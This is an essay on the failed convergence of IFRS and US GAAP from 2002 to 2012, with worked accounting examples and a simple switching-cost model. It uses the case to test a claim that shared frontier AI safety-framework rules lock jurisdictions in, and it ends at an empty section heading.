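# The Failed Convergence of IFRS and US GAAP, and What It Implies for Frontier AI Rules

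## Background: two sets of accounting rules and a claim about lock-in

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, and securities law sets the rules for preparing them. Two sets of rules cover most of the world's capital markets. American listed companies must use Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (US GAAP). Most other large markets use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which are used in more than 140 jurisdictions (IFRS Foundation, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). In 2002 the boards that write the two sets agreed to bring them closer together, and for several years the United States considered replacing its own rules with the international ones, but it never did.

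Some governments have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and their rules resemble one another. One view is that once the large jurisdictions share a common pattern, none of them will be able to leave it. Accounting is a good test of this reasoning because the pressure for a single standard was strong and the effort to reach one lasted more than a decade.

### What an accounting standard does

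An accounting standard sets when a company records a cost or a sale, at what amount, and in which part of the accounts. The same cash spending can produce a different profit under a different standard, because a year's profit depends on which costs the company charges to that year.

Suppose a carmaker spends $100 million on developing a new model. Under US GAAP it generally "expenses" the whole sum, charging it against profit at once. The accounting firm KPMG notes that films, websites, cloud computing and software have American rules of their own. Under the IFRS standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, the company also expenses research costs immediately, but it must record development spending as an asset, or "capitalise" it, from the point when the project passes six tests. A staff paper of the IASB, the board that writes IFRS, places these tests in paragraph 57 of the standard. The project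 must be technically feasible, and the company must intend to finish it, be able to use or sell the result, show that the result will probably bring in money, have the resources to finish it, and be able to measure the cost reliably. The company then charges the asset against profit in instalments over the years in which it sells the product.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all $100 million passes the tests, that the company spends it on the first day of year 1, and that the model goes on sale immediately and sells for five years. Before development costs the company earns $150 million a year. Leaving tax aside, the accounts look like this:

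| $ million | US GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost charged in year 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Profit in year 1 | 50 | 130 |
| Profit in each of years 2 to 5 | 150 | 130 |
| Total profit over five years | 650 | 650 |
| Asset remaining at the end of year 1 | 0 | 80 |

The same company has a first-year profit of $130 million under IFRS and $50 million under US GAAP. The gap reverses in later years, and total profit is eventually the same under both. But a company whose development budget keeps growing will report higher profit under IFRS for as long as the growth lasts.

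Neither treatment is clearly right. Expensing leaves managers little to decide, but the accounts then show no asset where the company may own a valuable one. Capitalising records the asset but depends on managers' judgement. KPMG considers technical feasibility the key test in practice, and IFRS does not define it. The IASB itself has used both treatments. Its separate standard for small and medium-sized companies required them to expense all research and development, and its staff later recommended giving those companies a choice. An older British standard, SSAP 13, offered such a choice. In a worked example from the accountancy body ACCA, a company with research costs of 125,000 and development costs of 490,000 had to charge 125,000 to profit under IAS 38, but could charge either 125,000 or 615,000 under SSAP 13.

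### Who writes the rules, who makes them binding and who pays

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes US GAAP. Its standards bind companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, accepts them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows the SEC to treat a private board's principles as "generally accepted" if the board meets certain criteria. In April 2003, the SEC found that the FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, met those criteria, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025).

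Under the same Act, companies that issue securities pay a yearly fee towards the FASB's budget, and the SEC reviews the fee each year. Each company's share depends on its market value. CFO Dive (2026) put the board's 2026 budget at $55.3 million and reported that the fee had fallen 11% from $32.8 million, which makes it about $29 million. The foundation has told the SEC that it takes no contributions from the accounting profession. The FASB therefore doesn't have to please donors, but politicians can still put pressure on it. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility*, Congress has threatened the FASB's budget over new rules on disclosing income taxes.

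The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes IFRS and is part of the IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation founded in 2001. The foundation's trustees appoint the IASB's members and raise its money, and a Monitoring Board of public authorities approves the trustees' appointments. None of these bodies can require a company to use IFRS, which has legal force only in jurisdictions that write it into their own law. The United States still takes part in the work. The SEC has a seat on the Monitoring Board alongside the European Commission, and at the end of 2025 two of the IASB's twelve members were American.

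Contributions to the IFRS Foundation are voluntary, whereas federal law requires companies to pay a fee that helps fund the FASB. The foundation reports income of £28.3 million for the IASB in 2025. Jurisdictions gave 48% of it, companies and similar donors gave 9%, and the other 43% was earned, mostly from licence fees for the standards. The IASB ran a deficit of £1.4 million that year, and the foundation ranks funding first among the risks it faces. Its donors include the four largest accounting firms, which gave about $866,000 each. Its listed US contributors are charities, companies and a professional body of accountants, and include no federal agency.

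### Convergence, adoption, endorsement, reconciliation, recognition

People often use these five words loosely, and much of the argument about whether the accounting effort "failed" depends on which one they mean.

Convergence means changing two sets of rules to make them more alike while both remain in force. If the FASB rewrote its standard so that the carmaker had to record an asset, American companies would still follow US GAAP, but their rules would match IFRS on that point. Convergence can therefore be partial, because it happens one standard at a time.

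Adoption means replacing a jurisdiction's own rules with an outside set. The European Union did this for the consolidated accounts of its listed companies, through a 2002 regulation that took effect in 2005. The United States considered adoption but did not do it.

Endorsement is a domestic check that each outside standard must pass before it becomes law. The EU adopted IFRS, but a new standard from the IASB binds European companies only after the European Commission has endorsed it, with advice from EFRAG. The European Commission's *On the activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024* puts EU funding for that year at €10 million, to support international reporting and auditing standards and to help bring them into EU law. Endorsement matters for any claim about lock-in because a jurisdiction that requires it can adopt a set of standards and still refuse the next addition.

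A reconciliation is a table showing how profit and equity under one set of rules would change under another. If the carmaker were a European company with shares in New York, its table would start with the IFRS profit of $130 million, subtract the $100 million charged at once under US GAAP, and add back the $20 million instalment to reach $50 million. A second line would reduce its equity by $80 million. The SEC used to require these tables from foreign companies that reported under IFRS. In a 2007 speech, an SEC official argued for ending the requirement quickly, saying that it cost the companies money and that investors seemed to get limited use from the tables.

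Recognition means accepting compliance with another jurisdiction's rules in place of one's own. The SEC stopped requiring the reconciliation table from IFRS filers in 2007. According to Mondaq's *Foreign Private Issuers In The Crosshairs; Nasdaq And The Sec Take Aim*, a "foreign private issuer" (roughly, a company formed abroad without strong American ownership or ties) may now file IFRS accounts in New York without reconciling them to US GAAP. The accounts must follow IFRS as the IASB issued them, so a version that a government altered when endorsing it would not qualify. Companies that use other home-country rules must still supply the table. The European Commission had also exempted US GAAP accounts from reconciliation to IFRS, a step that an SEC commissioner praised in remarks carried by IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation*.

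Recognition doesn't change either set of standards. The carmaker's profit is still $130 million under one set of rules and $50 million under the other, and investors who want to compare it with an American rival must make the adjustment themselves. A regulator can also withdraw recognition. In a September 2025 speech reported by Thomson Reuters, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the commission might review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not get full and stable funding.

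A jurisdiction can do several of these things at once. The United States took part in convergence, still practises recognition and has never adopted IFRS for its own companies.

### Frontier AI rules and the framework template

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Since 2023, several of the companies that build them have published frontier safety frameworks, which began as voluntary commitments. In them, developers state which severe risks they test their most capable models for, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. They also state what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold, such as tightening security or holding back a release.

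Lawmakers and regulators in California, the European Union and elsewhere have since built legal duties on the same practice. The common pattern, here called the framework template, requires a developer to write a framework, follow it, disclose it and report serious incidents. An accounting standard is more detailed and can determine whether a particular $100 million is an expense. The framework template leaves much of the content to the developer, so two jurisdictions can share it and still expect rather different things of the same company.

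### The lock-in claim

Lock-in occurs when a rule persists because leaving it is more burdensome than keeping it, even if a better rule exists. The claim about frontier AI is that once jurisdictions converge on the framework template, large ones can no longer depart from it. The reasoning is that when several jurisdictions share a rule, a company operating in all of them can comply once, and outsiders can compare companies across borders. Each new member adds to these gains, so the next jurisdiction has more reason to match. Companies, lawyers and auditors also build their systems and training around the shared rule, so a jurisdiction that left would lose the gains and have to pay for rebuilding. According to this argument, convergence will continue to completion once it starts, and the shared rule will then be hard to change.

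Let *B* be a jurisdiction's gain from using the same rule as others, *C* its cost of switching rules, and *D* the value it places on having its own rule, whether because that rule suits its companies better or because it wants to keep control. All three are measured over the same period. An outsider adopts the shared rule when *B* > *C* + *D*, and a member leaves it when *D* > *B* + *C*. If *D* is between *B* − *C* and *B* + *C*, neither switches.

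The switching cost thus holds members in, as the argument requires, but it also keeps out a jurisdiction with an elaborate rulebook of its own, which large jurisdictions are most likely to have. Convergence will complete itself only if *B* grows to exceed *C* and *D* combined. Recognition makes that harder because it gives an outsider some of the benefits of a common rule without the expense of switching, and *B* counts only the gains beyond those. Keeping a shared rule in place is easier, because a high switching cost can hold members in even where the gains from matching are modest.

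So the claim contains two predictions, and either could fail without the other:

1. Strong pressure brings large jurisdictions to one standard.
2. Rules that jurisdictions already share stay shared.

In accounting, the first prediction would fail if a large market came under heavy pressure to accept the common standard but kept its own. The second would fail if the two boards issued matching standards and one of them later changed its version alone. If the standards continue to match, that only weakly supports the second prediction, since both boards may still like the rule. Better tests are cases where one board had come to prefer something else (*D* above zero) and had to decide whether the change was worth the trouble.

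In its strong form, the lock-in claim is that jurisdictions must end up on one standard and stay there, so a single clear counterexample refutes it. The weak form is that they tend to do so, which allows for exceptions. Against the weak form, the accounting case is one observation, useful mainly for what it shows about the steps in the argument, such as whether the gains from sharing a standard were smaller than expected or the cost of switching was higher.

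Defenders of even the strong form can always reply that the pressure was never strong enough, or that convergence was never properly under way. That reply is circular if the only evidence for it is that the United States stayed out. The strength of the pressure has to be judged from what governments, regulators and companies were doing before anyone knew the result.

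## 1973 to 2007: how pressure for a single global standard built up

By the end of 2007 the European Union, Australia and dozens of smaller jurisdictions required IFRS, and the SEC had agreed to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies without a reconciliation to US GAAP. Pressure for a single global standard was now strong, and the SEC had created a good part of it, but no one yet knew whether the United States would give in to it.

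### From a committee to a board

In 1973 professional accountancy bodies from several countries set up the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), the forerunner of the IASB. The SEC supported the American profession's part in it, according to IFRS Foundation staff (2012). The committee could write common standards, but no country had to use them.

In a 1997 report to Congress, the SEC encouraged the International Accounting Standards Committee to develop a core set of standards for companies that sell securities across borders. In 2000 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, endorsed those standards for cross-border listings, and the SEC played a leading role in that decision. At this stage the international standards were a convenience for companies with shares on several exchanges, and domestic companies could ignore them.

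In 1999 the SEC took a leading role in redesigning the committee's organisation, governance and funding. The reform produced the IASB in 2001 and changed the goal to developing a single set of global standards. The IFRS Foundation's staff wrote this history in October 2012, just after the SEC's staff had published a lukewarm report on IFRS, so they had a reason to remind the SEC of its earlier enthusiasm. But the events they list are on the public record.

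### 2002: Europe adopts and the American board agrees to converge

In June 2002 the EU adopted a regulation requiring companies incorporated in a member state and publicly traded in the EU to prepare their consolidated accounts under the IASB's standards (IFRS), as endorsed by the EU. The SEC's *First-Time Application of International Financial Reporting Standards* (2005) summarises the regulation, which applied to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2005. Australia and some other countries set similar requirements for the same date. The EU regulation gave the IASB its first very large market, about 7,000 companies.

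The United States also had reasons to look abroad. Enron, an energy trader that had kept debts in partnerships outside its balance sheet, went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as assets. Critics blamed the detail of US GAAP, arguing that long rules with numerical thresholds let companies follow the letter of a standard while defeating its purpose. Enron supports that criticism better than WorldCom, which simply broke the rules. But together the two cases made it hard to present American accounting as the model for other countries. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who then chaired the IASB's trustees, told the World Congress of Accountants in 2002 that it was not reasonable to treat US GAAP as the world's standard by default. In the same remarks, which the Journal of Accountancy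 printed, he said the American authorities seemed sympathetic to finding common solutions.

On 18 September 2002 the FASB and IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut, and made two pledges, recorded in *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002). They would use their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable", and they would coordinate future work to keep them compatible. The two-page text never used the word "convergence", as Compliance Week pointed out. The SEC and the European Commission issued statements welcoming the agreement, collected in IAS Plus' *IASB and FASB agreement on convergence* (2002).

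The pledge to stay compatible came close to a promise that the two boards' standards would not diverge. But the boards promised only their "best efforts", with no deadline or arbiter, and neither could bind the governments that gave its standards legal force. The agreement did change the boards' working routine, since each was now expected to ask what the other was doing when it took up a new subject.

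### The cost of New York and the 2006 memorandum

European companies had a more immediate complaint. The SEC still required any foreign company that did not use US GAAP throughout to include the reconciliation table in Form 20-F, an annual report due within six months of the year-end. Chao and Horng (2013) write in *Does the SEC's Waiver of IFRS to U.S. GAAP Reconciliation* that the SEC's main motive was to protect American investors who might not know foreign accounting, but that the requirement also implied that American standards were better than the alternatives. Once the EU had imposed IFRS on its listed companies, the requirement implied that the standards the EU had chosen were inferior to American ones.

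The SEC's staff answered with a "roadmap", a list of steps that would end the requirement for IFRS users by 2009. In February 2006 the SEC (2006) noted that its chairman, Christopher Cox, had recently stressed in public the agency's commitment to the roadmap. The legal news site TheCorporateCounsel.net reported in *FASB and IASB Issue MOU on Converging Accounting Standards* (2006) that ending the requirement depended on progress with convergence, and that convergence was not widely popular.

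The roadmap changed what the boards worked on. Tweedie (2006), the IASB's chairman, told a US Senate committee that the boards no longer had to concentrate on a "possibly endless series of changes" just to get the reconciliation requirement removed. They had agreed with the SEC and the European Commission that where both boards' standards on a subject were poor, they would write a new common standard instead of trying to make the old ones agree.

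That principle shaped the memorandum of 27 February 2006, the FASB and IASB's *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP* (2006). It covered 21 areas and divided the work into two tracks:

- **Short-term projects.** The boards would decide by 2008 whether to remove major differences in selected areas and, where the answer was yes, finish or nearly finish the work by then. Garrett (2006), in *FASB and IASB Enter Into Memorandum of Understanding*, lists among them the option to measure some items at fair value, impairment (writing down assets that have lost value), income tax, investment property, research and development, and events after the year-end.
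- **Joint projects.** In areas where both sets of rules needed improvement, the boards promised only continued progress by 2008. The work programme included revenue recognition, leases and the presentation of financial statements.

Research and development, the subject of the carmaker example, was therefore on the list of differences to tackle by 2008, but the two sets of rules still treat it differently. The joint projects took much longer, and only some produced matching standards.

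The boards were working towards common standards, but the European Commission saw convergence largely as a way to get European accounts accepted in US markets, which could happen with many differences still in place. Charlie McCreevy, the EU commissioner for the internal market, welcomed the memorandum as a step towards mutual recognition of accounting standards between the EU and the United States, in a statement reposted in Mondo Visione's *Accounting* (2006).

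### The SEC's 2007 rule

In July 2007 the SEC proposed to stop requiring foreign companies that used IFRS to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. It received about 125 comment letters and approved the change unanimously before the end of the year, two years ahead of the roadmap's deadline. The SEC explains its reasoning at length in *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008). The rule applied to financial years ending after 15 November 2007, so many companies could use it for the accounts they were already preparing.

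A foreign company could now leave out the table if its notes stated "unreservedly and explicitly" that the accounts complied with IFRS as issued by the IASB, and if its auditor gave an unqualified opinion confirming this. Under these rules, the European carmaker could have filed only its IFRS profit.

The immediate effect was small. About 140 of roughly 1,100 foreign companies registered with the SEC were already filing accounts that might qualify. The SEC expected the number to rise because Canada, with about 500 registrants, and Israel, with 80, had announced a move to IFRS. It estimated that each company would save 132 hours a year, or 5% of the work on its annual report. At the SEC's assumed rate of $400 an hour for outside professionals, that comes to about $39,600 in fees plus 33 hours of staff time. Two registrants, Diageo and Syngenta, said the real cost was higher. Even several times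 that sum would be minor for a multinational, which suggests that the European objection was at least partly about status.

#### Why only the IASB's own text

Many commenters wanted the SEC to go further. Some asked it to accept national or regional versions of IFRS, particularly the EU's. Others proposed that a company using such a version, or its own country's rules, reconcile to the IASB's IFRS instead of US GAAP. The SEC rejected all these proposals because it thought they would do less to foster a single set of global standards. It also pointed out that under its own approach investors would have only one version of IFRS to learn.

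The restriction gave companies a reason to stay close to the common text. A company using a local version could still qualify if its accounts satisfied both versions and its auditor confirmed it. If a government changed IFRS so that accounts could not satisfy both, its own companies listed in New York would have to pay for reconciliation.

In its 2007 cost-benefit analysis, the SEC itself argued that IFRS would have network effects. It reasoned that each company that used IFRS would add to the incentive for others to switch, because a company that didn't might come to look like an outlier among its competitors for capital. The SEC gave this as a reason to encourage IFRS, and it is the same mechanism that underlies the lock-in claim.

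#### What the SEC assumed

The decision relied on several expectations, including that the IASB would obtain stable and independent funding. At the time, the board depended on levies and voluntary private donations, and fewer than 200 companies and organisations took part. Several investors objected that voluntary money could compromise the board's independence, or appear to. The trustees had agreed in June 2006 that a new funding system should be broad-based, put enough pressure on free riders, provide money without conditions, and divide the burden among countries according to the size of their economies. The SEC noted that Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already moved to a levy or a national payment, and thought supporting such efforts would do more good than keeping the reconciliation.

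The United States did not follow them. In 2012 the IFRS Foundation's staff estimated that a proportionate American contribution would be just over £4 million a year, but they expected to collect £1.3 million. Americans then held between 20% and 25% of the seats in the foundation's bodies. The trustees had been discussing a publicly backed funding arrangement with the SEC since 2009 but had not found one. In 2025 the SEC's chairman cited unstable funding as a reason to revisit the rule, although the American shortfall had contributed to the problem.

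The SEC also assumed that convergence would continue. It did not insist on a particular degree of similarity between the two sets of rules, saying that the robustness of the process mattered more. Several commenters, including the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, warned that ending the reconciliation requirement would slow convergence. The SEC replied that capital markets would continue to provide an incentive for common standards with or without it.

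The commenters had the stronger argument, at least on the evidence then available. The prospect of ending the reconciliation had been one of the main incentives for the work, and ending it early removed that incentive. The SEC identified a smaller version of the same effect. Some foreign companies had chosen the options within IFRS that matched US GAAP to avoid an extra line in the reconciliation table, and they would now have no reason to do so. In the lock-in model, recognition had lowered *B*.

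The SEC also assumed that companies applied IFRS consistently enough, because its staff had found no more serious problems in IFRS accounts than in American ones. It believed, too, that investors could work with both systems side by side. It was less certain about its own influence. It acknowledged that it had a less direct relationship with the IASB than with the FASB, and that its view would be one of many the international board heard. Its limited influence was tolerable when only foreign companies used IFRS, but would matter much more if American companies did too. The SEC had already asked for comments on that possibility in August 2007.

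### What happened to markets after reconciliation ended

If the tables had given investors important information, removing them should have had a visible effect, perhaps thinner trading or shareholders demanding a higher return. Opinion was divided beforehand. Fitch, a credit rating agency, told the SEC that it paid little attention to the tables, while the CFA Institute called them an efficient way to spot material differences. Two committees of the American Accounting Association, an academic body, reached opposite conclusions about the SEC's decision.

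Research since then, including several early studies reviewed by Chao and Horng, has not settled the matter. Jiang, Petroni and Wang (2010) found that investors reacted to foreign annual reports in 2008 much as they had in 2007, and that companies published faster without the table. Kim, Li and Li (2012) compared foreign companies that used IFRS with others that did not. Among the IFRS users, they found no greater change in how easily the shares traded, and no significant effect on the cost of equity (the return shareholders require) or on the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. Han and He (2013), however, found that the cost of equity for foreign companies rose significantly. The first year without the tables was also the year of the financial crisis, which makes any before-and-after comparison less reliable.

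A later review, in Chao and Horng's *The Effects of Relaxing the Reconciliation Requirement* (2020), adds a study by Byard, Mashruwala and Suh (2017). In that study, trading volume around earnings announcements indicated that investors came to see IFRS companies as less comparable with American ones. This drawback is plausible, and it is roughly what the CFA Institute had predicted.

Chao and Horng also tested the quality of the accounts. In their 2013 paper, foreign companies using IFRS smoothed their profits more and recognised losses later than a matched group that still reconciled to US GAAP, but their reported figures tracked share prices more closely. In the 2020 paper, they looked at companies that switched standards voluntarily after the rule. Managers combined accounting adjustments with real changes, such as cutting discretionary spending, to reach profit targets. Chao and Horng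 conclude that companies exploited the extra discretion. But they found the same pattern among companies that had switched to US GAAP, and their samples were small, so it is hard to attribute the behaviour to IFRS.

The studies provide stronger evidence against a disaster than against a modest loss of comparability. This matters for the lock-in claim because markets appear to have coped with two sets of accounting standards on one exchange. If using two systems had been very costly, the case for moving to one would have been much stronger.

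### Did countries adopt because others had?

IFRS adoption spread quickly in these years. In *Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS* (2013, published in the *Accounting Review* in 2014), Ramanna and Sletten tested whether adoption by some countries made others more likely to adopt. Their data covered 92 jurisdictions from 2003 to 2008, counting the EU and its associated states as one because they had decided together. Over that period, the number of jurisdictions with no IFRS activity fell from 61 to 30, and the number requiring IFRS for all listed companies rose from 18 to 32.

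They gave each jurisdiction a score for each year: 1 for no IFRS activity, 2 for partial steps such as a convergence project or voluntary use, and 3 for full adoption. They then estimated how much it stood to gain from joining. In its simplest form, the measure for country *i* is

*Network*ᵢ = (trade of *i* with all full adopters) ÷ (GDP of *i*)

The study took the set of full adopters from the previous year, and trade and GDP from three years earlier. Countries typically announced the decision about two years before it took effect, and the longer lag was meant to keep the decision itself from altering the trade figures. The preferred version used trade predicted from those earlier figures. The study regressed the adoption score on this measure, allowed its effect to vary with the size of the economy, and removed fixed differences between countries.

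The table shows the change in score associated with moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of network value, as a fraction of one step on the scale.

| Size of economy | Fixed country differences removed | With year effects and further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 46% | 36% |
| Average | 25% | 15% |
| Largest quarter | 5% | −7% |

The further controls covered rival explanations, such as World Bank pressure, growing trade with countries outside IFRS, internet use and the arrival of the big audit firms. Using actual past trade instead of predicted trade gave a similar pattern with smaller effects (17%, 7% and −3% with the full controls).

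The result supports the lock-in mechanism for small countries. The head of Ghana's accountancy body said in 2006 that his country "had no choice but to wake up and join the bandwagon". The estimated pull is close to zero for the largest economies, which are the ones the claim about frontier AI concerns. Ramanna and Sletten suggest that foreigners will trade with and invest in a big market whatever accounting rules it uses.

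Even the result for small countries calls for caution. Other statistical models gave weaker support, and one showed no difference by size. The study relied on trade because it lacked enough data on cross-border investment, where accounting might be expected to matter most. Much of the effect also came from the EU first counting as a full adopter in 2006. That year, among countries with no IFRS activity, average predicted trade with full adopters jumped to 5.6% of GDP, from 1.3% in 2005. Without EU trade, one version of the measure was only weakly significant and the other was not significant. The apparent bandwagon may have been mostly small countries following one very large trading partner.

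An earlier paper by Ramanna and Sletten, *Why do countries adopt International Financial Reporting Standards?*, supports the same conclusion. Among 102 countries outside the EU, more powerful ones were less likely to adopt IFRS. Ramanna and Sletten interpreted this as unwillingness to hand standard-setting to an international body, which corresponds to a high value of *D* in the lock-in model. Ramanna (2009), in *Why do countries adopt IFRS?*, counted at least 40 countries that still required domestic standards in 2007, including Brazil, Canada, China, India, Japan and the United States. Canada had already announced that it would move to IFRS, so size alone did not determine whether a country adopted the standards.

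### The IAS 39 carve-out

The EU, the largest adopter, never accepted the IASB's text in full. In 2004, before most of its companies had to use IFRS, it removed parts of IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as loans and derivatives. In 2007, the remaining part of this "carve-out" concerned hedge accounting.

Suppose a bank has lent money at a fixed rate and buys a derivative to protect itself against a rise in interest rates. Rates then rise, so the derivative gains €2 million and the loan loses €2 million in value. The bank is no better or worse off. But accounting rules normally record the derivative at its market value and the loan at its original cost, so the accounts would show a profit of €2 million. Hedge accounting lets the bank record both changes together if it meets certain conditions. The EU's version relaxed those conditions for certain instruments.

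Few companies used the EU's carve-out. Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Lloyds all told the SEC that they did not, and the European Commission said it had no practical significance for the vast majority of EU companies listed in the United States. Because the EU had loosened a requirement rather than adding a conflicting one, a bank could comply with both the EU and IASB versions by not using the carve-out. The 2007 rule gave banks a reason to do this. Those already registered in New York that had used the carve-out could reconcile to the IASB's version for two financial years, but then had to comply with it fully or go back to reconciling to US GAAP.

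The EU's carve-out was a real departure by a large adopter, but it was easy to make because the EU changed only a few provisions and left its companies free to ignore the change. The EU also acted before IFRS had become compulsory for its companies, so the episode is better evidence of the terms on which a large jurisdiction joins than of whether it can leave once everyone has adapted. But the power the EU used to make the carve-out was permanent, and several European companies warned the SEC that complying with both versions of IFRS might become impossible if the EU endorsed a future standard late or refused to endorse it.

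## 2008 to 2012: the United States considers adopting IFRS and does not

In 2007 the SEC agreed to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies. Over the next five years it looked at whether to switch American companies to IFRS. It proposed a date for the switch, ordered a long staff study and considered a plan to write IFRS into US GAAP piece by piece, but the commissioners never voted on whether to go ahead.

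### The roadmap of November 2008

The SEC's commissioners voted unanimously on 27 August 2008 to release a proposed timetable for adopting IFRS, according to Bracewell's *SEC To Publish Proposed Roadmap For Use Of IFRS By U.S. Issuers* (2008). The SEC published it in November as *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements* (2008). Under the timetable, the SEC would decide in 2011 whether to require IFRS, and American companies might have to start using it in 2014. The SEC counted about 113 countries that already required or allowed IFRS for domestic listed companies.

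The plan had seven "milestones", of which four were conditions for the change:

- better accounting standards;
- a more accountable and more securely funded parent body for the IASB;
- the ability to file IFRS accounts as machine-readable data;
- enough education and training in IFRS.

The rest were steps for the SEC itself, which would let some companies switch early, schedule the rule-making and put the requirement into effect. Even if all went well, it would require IFRS only if it judged that the change served the public interest and protected investors.

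Few companies could have switched early. A company had to be among the 20 largest listed companies in its industry worldwide, and more of those 20 had to use IFRS than any other set of rules. The SEC estimated that at least 110 of its roughly 12,000 American registrants would qualify, and that they made up about 12% of the US stock market by value. It hoped to learn from them what a conversion costs. It also expected the group to grow, because each switch would add to the IFRS count and might make other companies eligible.

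The SEC again reasoned from network effects, but it noticed that a company that switches to IFRS pays the whole cost of its own conversion, while everyone who invests in companies using IFRS benefits from easier comparison. Some companies would therefore stay with US GAAP even where a switch would benefit investors as a group. A voluntary system may never gain the momentum that the lock-in claim depends on.

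The SEC estimated that conversion would cost about $32 million per company over the first three years, or $3.5 billion for the 110 companies. It started from an estimate by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, based on a survey of about 100 European companies, that a typical listed company spent 0.05% of its revenue on preparing its first IFRS accounts. The SEC raised the rate to 0.125% because American companies must file three years of audited figures and comply with American rules on internal controls. It assumed that costs would fall by 75% in the second year and by a further 90% in the third, so about $25 million would come in the first year. Multiplying the $32 million by 12,000 would give a meaningless total, because the 110 were some of the largest companies in the world. The SEC produced no comparable figure for the small companies that made up most of its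 register.

The gain from adopting IFRS was harder to estimate. The SEC pointed out that American companies made up a large part of the world's stock market, so foreign investors probably already understood US GAAP well. The SEC thought this might change as other markets grew. In the lock-in model, *B* was smaller for the United States than for a country whose rules few foreigners had learned.

### October 2008 and the G20

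The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, between the vote and the publication of the roadmap. Four weeks later, the IASB hurriedly changed one of its rules under pressure from European governments.

Banks had to record bonds held for trading at market value and deduct any fall in value from profit. IFRS did not let a bank move such bonds into a category carried at cost, but US GAAP did in rare circumstances. European banks and governments complained that this put European banks at a disadvantage, and the European Commission was prepared to cut more out of IAS 39 if the IASB did nothing. On 13 October the IASB allowed the transfers. It skipped its usual public consultation and let companies backdate a transfer to 1 July. The EU endorsed the change two days later.

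Backdating mattered because prices had collapsed in the meantime. Suppose a bank held bonds worth €95 million on 1 July and €80 million on 30 September. Under the old rule, it would report a €15 million loss for the quarter. If it moved the bonds with effect from 1 July, it would carry them at €95 million and report no loss, unless it had evidence that the borrowers would not pay.

The EU had got the common text changed by threatening to depart from it. Americans could reasonably ask what would happen when European and American interests differed. But the FASB was not much better protected from political pressure. In March 2009 members of a House subcommittee pressed its chairman to relax the American rules on market values, and the board did so within about three weeks. The IFRS Foundation's staff later acknowledged that both the FASB and the IASB had come under political pressure during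 the crisis. The foundation's Monitoring Board, set up in 2009, was meant to make the organisation more accountable.

The crisis also produced political support for a single standard. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, called on the standard-setters to work towards one. In September 2009 they asked the two boards to finish their convergence work by June 2011. The G20 had no power over the SEC or the boards, and the boards missed the deadline.

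### From a date to a work plan

Mary Schapiro succeeded Christopher Cox as the SEC's chair in January 2009. She had told the senators considering her appointment that she would not feel bound by his roadmap. But in February 2010, the commissioners reaffirmed their support for a single set of global standards and said that IFRS was best placed to become that set, including in the United States. They also ordered the SEC's staff to carry out a "work plan" that would inform their decision.

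Jenifer Minke-Girard, an accountant on the SEC's staff, later summarised the project in a speech (Minke-Girard 2012, *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments*). The staff studied whether IFRS was complete enough and applied well enough, whether the IASB was independent, and whether investors understood its standards. They also studied how adoption would affect other regulators and companies, and whether the United States had enough trained people.

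The early-use proposal never took effect, so the SEC lost its intended source of evidence on American conversion costs. The commission had planned to vote in 2011 on requiring IFRS from 2015 at the earliest, but postponed the vote to 2012, according to the accounting firm article *SEC staff issues final report but IFRS decision still to come*. In February 2012 an SEC staff member said that a decision was "a few months away".

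### The plan to change US GAAP from within

The staff described one way of using IFRS in the SEC's *Work Plan for the Consideration of Incorporating International Financial Reporting Standards* (2011), published that May. Paul Beswick, then the deputy chief accountant, had outlined the idea in December 2010. It became known as "condorsement" because it combined convergence with endorsement:

1. US GAAP would remain the legal standard, and the FASB would remain responsible for it.
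2. Over perhaps five to seven years, the FASB would remove the existing differences by changing American standards to match IFRS.
3. The FASB would review each new IASB standard before writing it into US GAAP. It could modify or add to the text where the public interest and the protection of investors required this.
4. At the end, a company that complied with US GAAP should also be able to state that it complied with IFRS.

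The carmaker from the earlier example would still have reported under rules called US GAAP, but its first-year profit would have risen from $50 million to $130 million once the FASB replaced its rule on development costs with the international one.

The staff described this method to show that the SEC had more choices than requiring IFRS at once or rejecting it, and that it could use IFRS without giving up its authority. They did not present it as their preferred method. Their survey of other countries supported their argument. Very few countries let the IASB's standards take effect without a local step, and most reviewed each standard first. China kept its own standards and moved them closer to IFRS.

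The IFRS Foundation's staff liked the local review but doubted that a gradual transition would work. They had found no country that had adopted IFRS one standard at a time, and those that had considered it had chosen a single switch. The standards refer to one another, so a company using only some of them would face gaps and contradictions. Its accounts would also change every year for most of a decade, which would make its results hard to compare over time. The staff preferred to allow or require American companies with large foreign operations to use IFRS, while the rest kept US GAAP for longer. Those companies would become easier to compare with foreign rivals but harder to compare with domestic ones.

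### A final report without a recommendation

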